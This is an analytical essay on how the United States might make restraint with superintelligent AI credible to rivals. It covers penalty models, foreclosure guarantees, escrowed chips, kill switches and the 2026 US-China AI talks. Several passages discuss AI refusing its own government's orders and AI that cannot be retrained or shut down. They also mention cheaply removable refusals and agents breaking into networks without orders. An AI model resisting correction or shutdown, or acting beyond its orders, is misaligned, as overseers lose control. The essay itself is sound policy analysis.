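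When a state wants to show restraint, the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from being believed. The reverse is true in an ordinary crisis, when a state wants to show that it is ready to fight. A determined government then has more to gain from being believed than one that is bluffing, so it is willing to spend more on mobilising troops.

A penalty that falls only on exploitation works differently, because it can change what the aggressive government does. If that government would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, a penalty of 60 would still leave it 40 ahead, but a penalty of 120 would leave it 20 behind, so it would leave the rival alone. The rival still couldn't tell which type of government it faced, because both would make the same promise, but it wouldn't need to, because both would keep it. A deposit of 120 that the state would forfeit by exploiting a rival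 would have the same effect.

A large enough penalty could even reveal the aggressive type, if that type would lose by leaving its advantage unused. Suppose an aggressive government would lose 60 this way, because it fears that others will catch up, and the penalty is 160. If it made the promise, it would lose 60 whether it kept the promise or broke it. It would therefore refuse and accept war, in which it would lose only 50. The refusal would show the rival that the government is aggressive, but it would also lead to war.

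This depends on whether anyone can still impose the penalty. If the aggressive government sees only a 50% chance of being penalized, the penalty has to exceed 200 to remove its motive, and at 10% it has to exceed 1,000. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a state with a decisive advantage may not need their cooperation. Some penalty would remain, since a government might prefer leading a prosperous and friendly world to ruling a hostile one, but Patell and Guest think it is probably too small to be convincing on its own.

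### How doubt can help

The rival's calculation is more encouraging. Suppose the rival would lose 50 from a preventive war and 500 from being trampled. If the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage, the rival should attack when it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 10%. In Patell and Guest's model, changing intentions can ruin a promise in this way. Even if today's American government were certainly restrained, a 20% chance that it would become aggressive before gaining the advantage would be enough to cause a war.

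But the rival won't be certain that the leader will gain the advantage. If it puts that chance at 30%, it can tolerate up to a one-in-three chance that the leader would then trample it. If it also thinks that an attack has only an even chance of stopping the programme, and that a failed attack would leave the danger unchanged, that limit rises to two in three. The leader would have to do far less to reassure this rival than one that was sure of American supremacy.

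The best argument for trying to make restraint believable is Patell and Guest's view that promises too weak to reassure a rival government completely could still keep it below the point at which it would risk a war. If the rival expects to catch up in five years, the promises also have to hold for only that long.

Doubt about American power is helpful, but a run of impressive results could quickly remove it. American companies are trying to convince investors that superintelligence is near, which makes it harder for diplomats to reassure Beijing. Some steps meant to reassure rivals could also alarm them. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could have more oversight of secret programmes for AI-designed weapons, but acknowledge that announcing this might convince rivals that such weapons were coming.

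### Removing the option altogether

A state could go further and make itself unable to trample others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapon, or AI that had them but refused to use them against other countries, even if its own government ordered it to. If rivals were sure of such a guarantee, they wouldn't have to care about American intentions.

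The first difficulty is controlling the AI. Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways to get forbidden answers. Removing an ability may be no easier, because dangerous skills can develop from general ones. A system that is good at scientific research may help to invent a weapon without being asked, and the state could then use the weapon without the AI. A guarantee that ruled this out might have to forbid much useful science.

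Verification is harder still, because rivals would need to know both that the American systems they had heard of were harmless and that there were no others. Inspectors could examine a particular model, but anyone with a copy can cheaply train away its refusals after they leave. To rule out secret models, inspectors would have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. American companies would be reluctant to show them much, because rivals could use the same access to learn how to build better AI. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verifying an agreement not to build superintelligence, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. At present, though, the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell AI to the public, and they use much of the same equipment for both.

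AI systems also help to build their successors, so a guarantee that covers one system is worth little if that system can help to train another without it. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to work on any successor that lacks the guarantee. But this requirement would make it harder for people to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong, and whoever wrote the original rules could impose them on everyone permanently.

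### Writing restraint into AI and law

A modest version of the idea would use model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty, as the United States has already promised to do in the United Nations Charter and in its Shanghai Communiqué with China. The government could publish its procedure for changing the rule, audit any removal of it, and limit access to model versions without it.

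The government could still remove the rule, but only after officials took several visible steps. A foreign government that trusted the audits could learn something from whether officials had taken those steps. It would also notice how Washington treats AI that refuses orders. In September 2026 an appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic partly because Claude might decline to help in an operation. Unless the full court reverses that decision, officials in Beijing have reason to think that an American model that refused to attack China would not stay in military service for long.

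A rule about sovereignty would also need an exception for defence, because most people accept that a country may fight to defend itself or an ally. Patell and Guest note that Washington partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran as help for another country's self-defence, and that it could justify violating a rival's sovereignty in the same way. The AI would then have to judge whether its own government was telling the truth about who had started a war.

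Congress could also claim more control over the use of force. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about any combat operation "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week. An attack carried out by machines in an afternoon could fall outside this definition, both because it was too short and because no service members took part. Even a better law would restrain only a president who still needed Congress, and secret operations are harder for its members to oversee. But Americans have their own reasons to want this kind of reform, which gives it an advantage over promises to foreigners.

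### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also propose stronger measures, which they admit are speculative and far outside what American officials would accept today. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it for breaking a promise not to trample a rival. If the deposit came back after a fixed time, the United States could wait and then attack. They therefore suggest depositing AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. Americans could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

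This is a clever way to make a permanent deposit bearable, but it has weaknesses. Nobody knows how large the deposit should be, and a sum that Congress would approve today might mean little to a state made rich by AI. The United States might take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked its rival. By then it might also have finished designing its weapons and no longer need the chips. The risk for the United States is that the host might use its leverage over a vital industry in an unrelated dispute.

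A dominant state could also build weapons that can't start a war. In 1986 Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields", weapons that fire only when their sensors confirm an enemy attack. They would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, since otherwise the United States could attack with the rest. Their owner would also have a motive to fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and an enemy would have a motive to hide a real one. A simpler lock might disable a missile when it enters a particular country's airspace, which would require detecting only the missile's location, not who started the war.

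Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would automatically shut down military data centres or other important assets if the United States struck first. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic penalty could still fail if it depended on other governments, and one built into machines could be disastrous if somebody triggered it with false evidence.

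### What middle powers could demand

So far the United States has been the one making the offer. In its newsletter, Forethought looks at the problem from the position of Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other rich democracies that are unlikely to build superintelligence themselves. It fears that the United States could come to produce as much as 99% of world output and leave them with little say. Its plan relies on Washington needing them now, because they supply chips and chip-making machines and could help the United States stay ahead of China.

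In the first stage, these countries would use this leverage to secure equal access to the best AI. They would host data centres, invest in American AI companies, and warn that they might sell chips and machines to China if Washington cut them off. Later they might demand "kill switches" that let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew their access. In the second stage, they would insist that any superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought thinks success at either stage would be enough.

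A penalty needs somebody able to impose it, and the plan accounts for this. The threat to turn to China is its least convincing part, because Taiwan, which makes so many of the chips, has the least reason to help Beijing. The other countries could probably make the threat more credibly, but they would have to act together, and Washington could offer one of them a better deal to abandon the others. A kill switch would work only until the United States could disable it, and a state with superintelligent AI probably could.

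Forethought acknowledges problems with the second stage. For the promise to be binding, Americans would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or destroy it. They would have to hand over political and military power permanently, which Forethought says might seem insane to them. Verifying the arrangement would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting a machine. Forethought thinks a gradual transfer is more realistic, with no clear moment at which people lose the ability to take control back.

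A state that had bound itself so thoroughly would no longer have the sole control of superintelligent AI that the strong claim requires. Its promise would be believable because it had accepted a new practical constraint. The allies would also have to act early, because their leverage shrinks as the American lead grows.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two leading countries, China and the United States, have begun to discuss AI, though not yet anything so ambitious. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that they had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, after Xi Jinping's state visit, Xinhua announced that they would establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (*Urgent*,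 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Before President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Americans hoped to use the talks to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct line for warning of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The day after the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent announced their agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

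VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this agreement. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer. In it, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

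A president could order an AI-directed attack on China without breaking the agreement, because it only requires that a human make the decision. The rule would reassure a rival more if it required many people to take part, since some of them might refuse. As it stands, it mainly protects against machines starting a war that neither government wants. The incident channel could also help prevent such a war. If an American AI system broke into Chinese networks without orders, as AI agents have already broken into companies, Washington could use the channel to say so before Beijing treated the break-in as an attack.

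Patell and Guest call private assurances of this kind "cheap talk" because an aggressive government could give them as easily as a restrained one. They still think diplomacy is worthwhile. Officials who meet regularly can work out more demanding commitments, find out whether the other side believes them, and notice when intentions begin to change. Because intentions can change, years of talks would help more than a single declaration.

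On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, The Straits Times reported. There may be good reasons for this policy, but it increases the shift in power that Chinese leaders have to fear, so they would need more assurance. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. A government that holds to this position is unlikely to deposit its chips abroad or let foreign inspectors count them.
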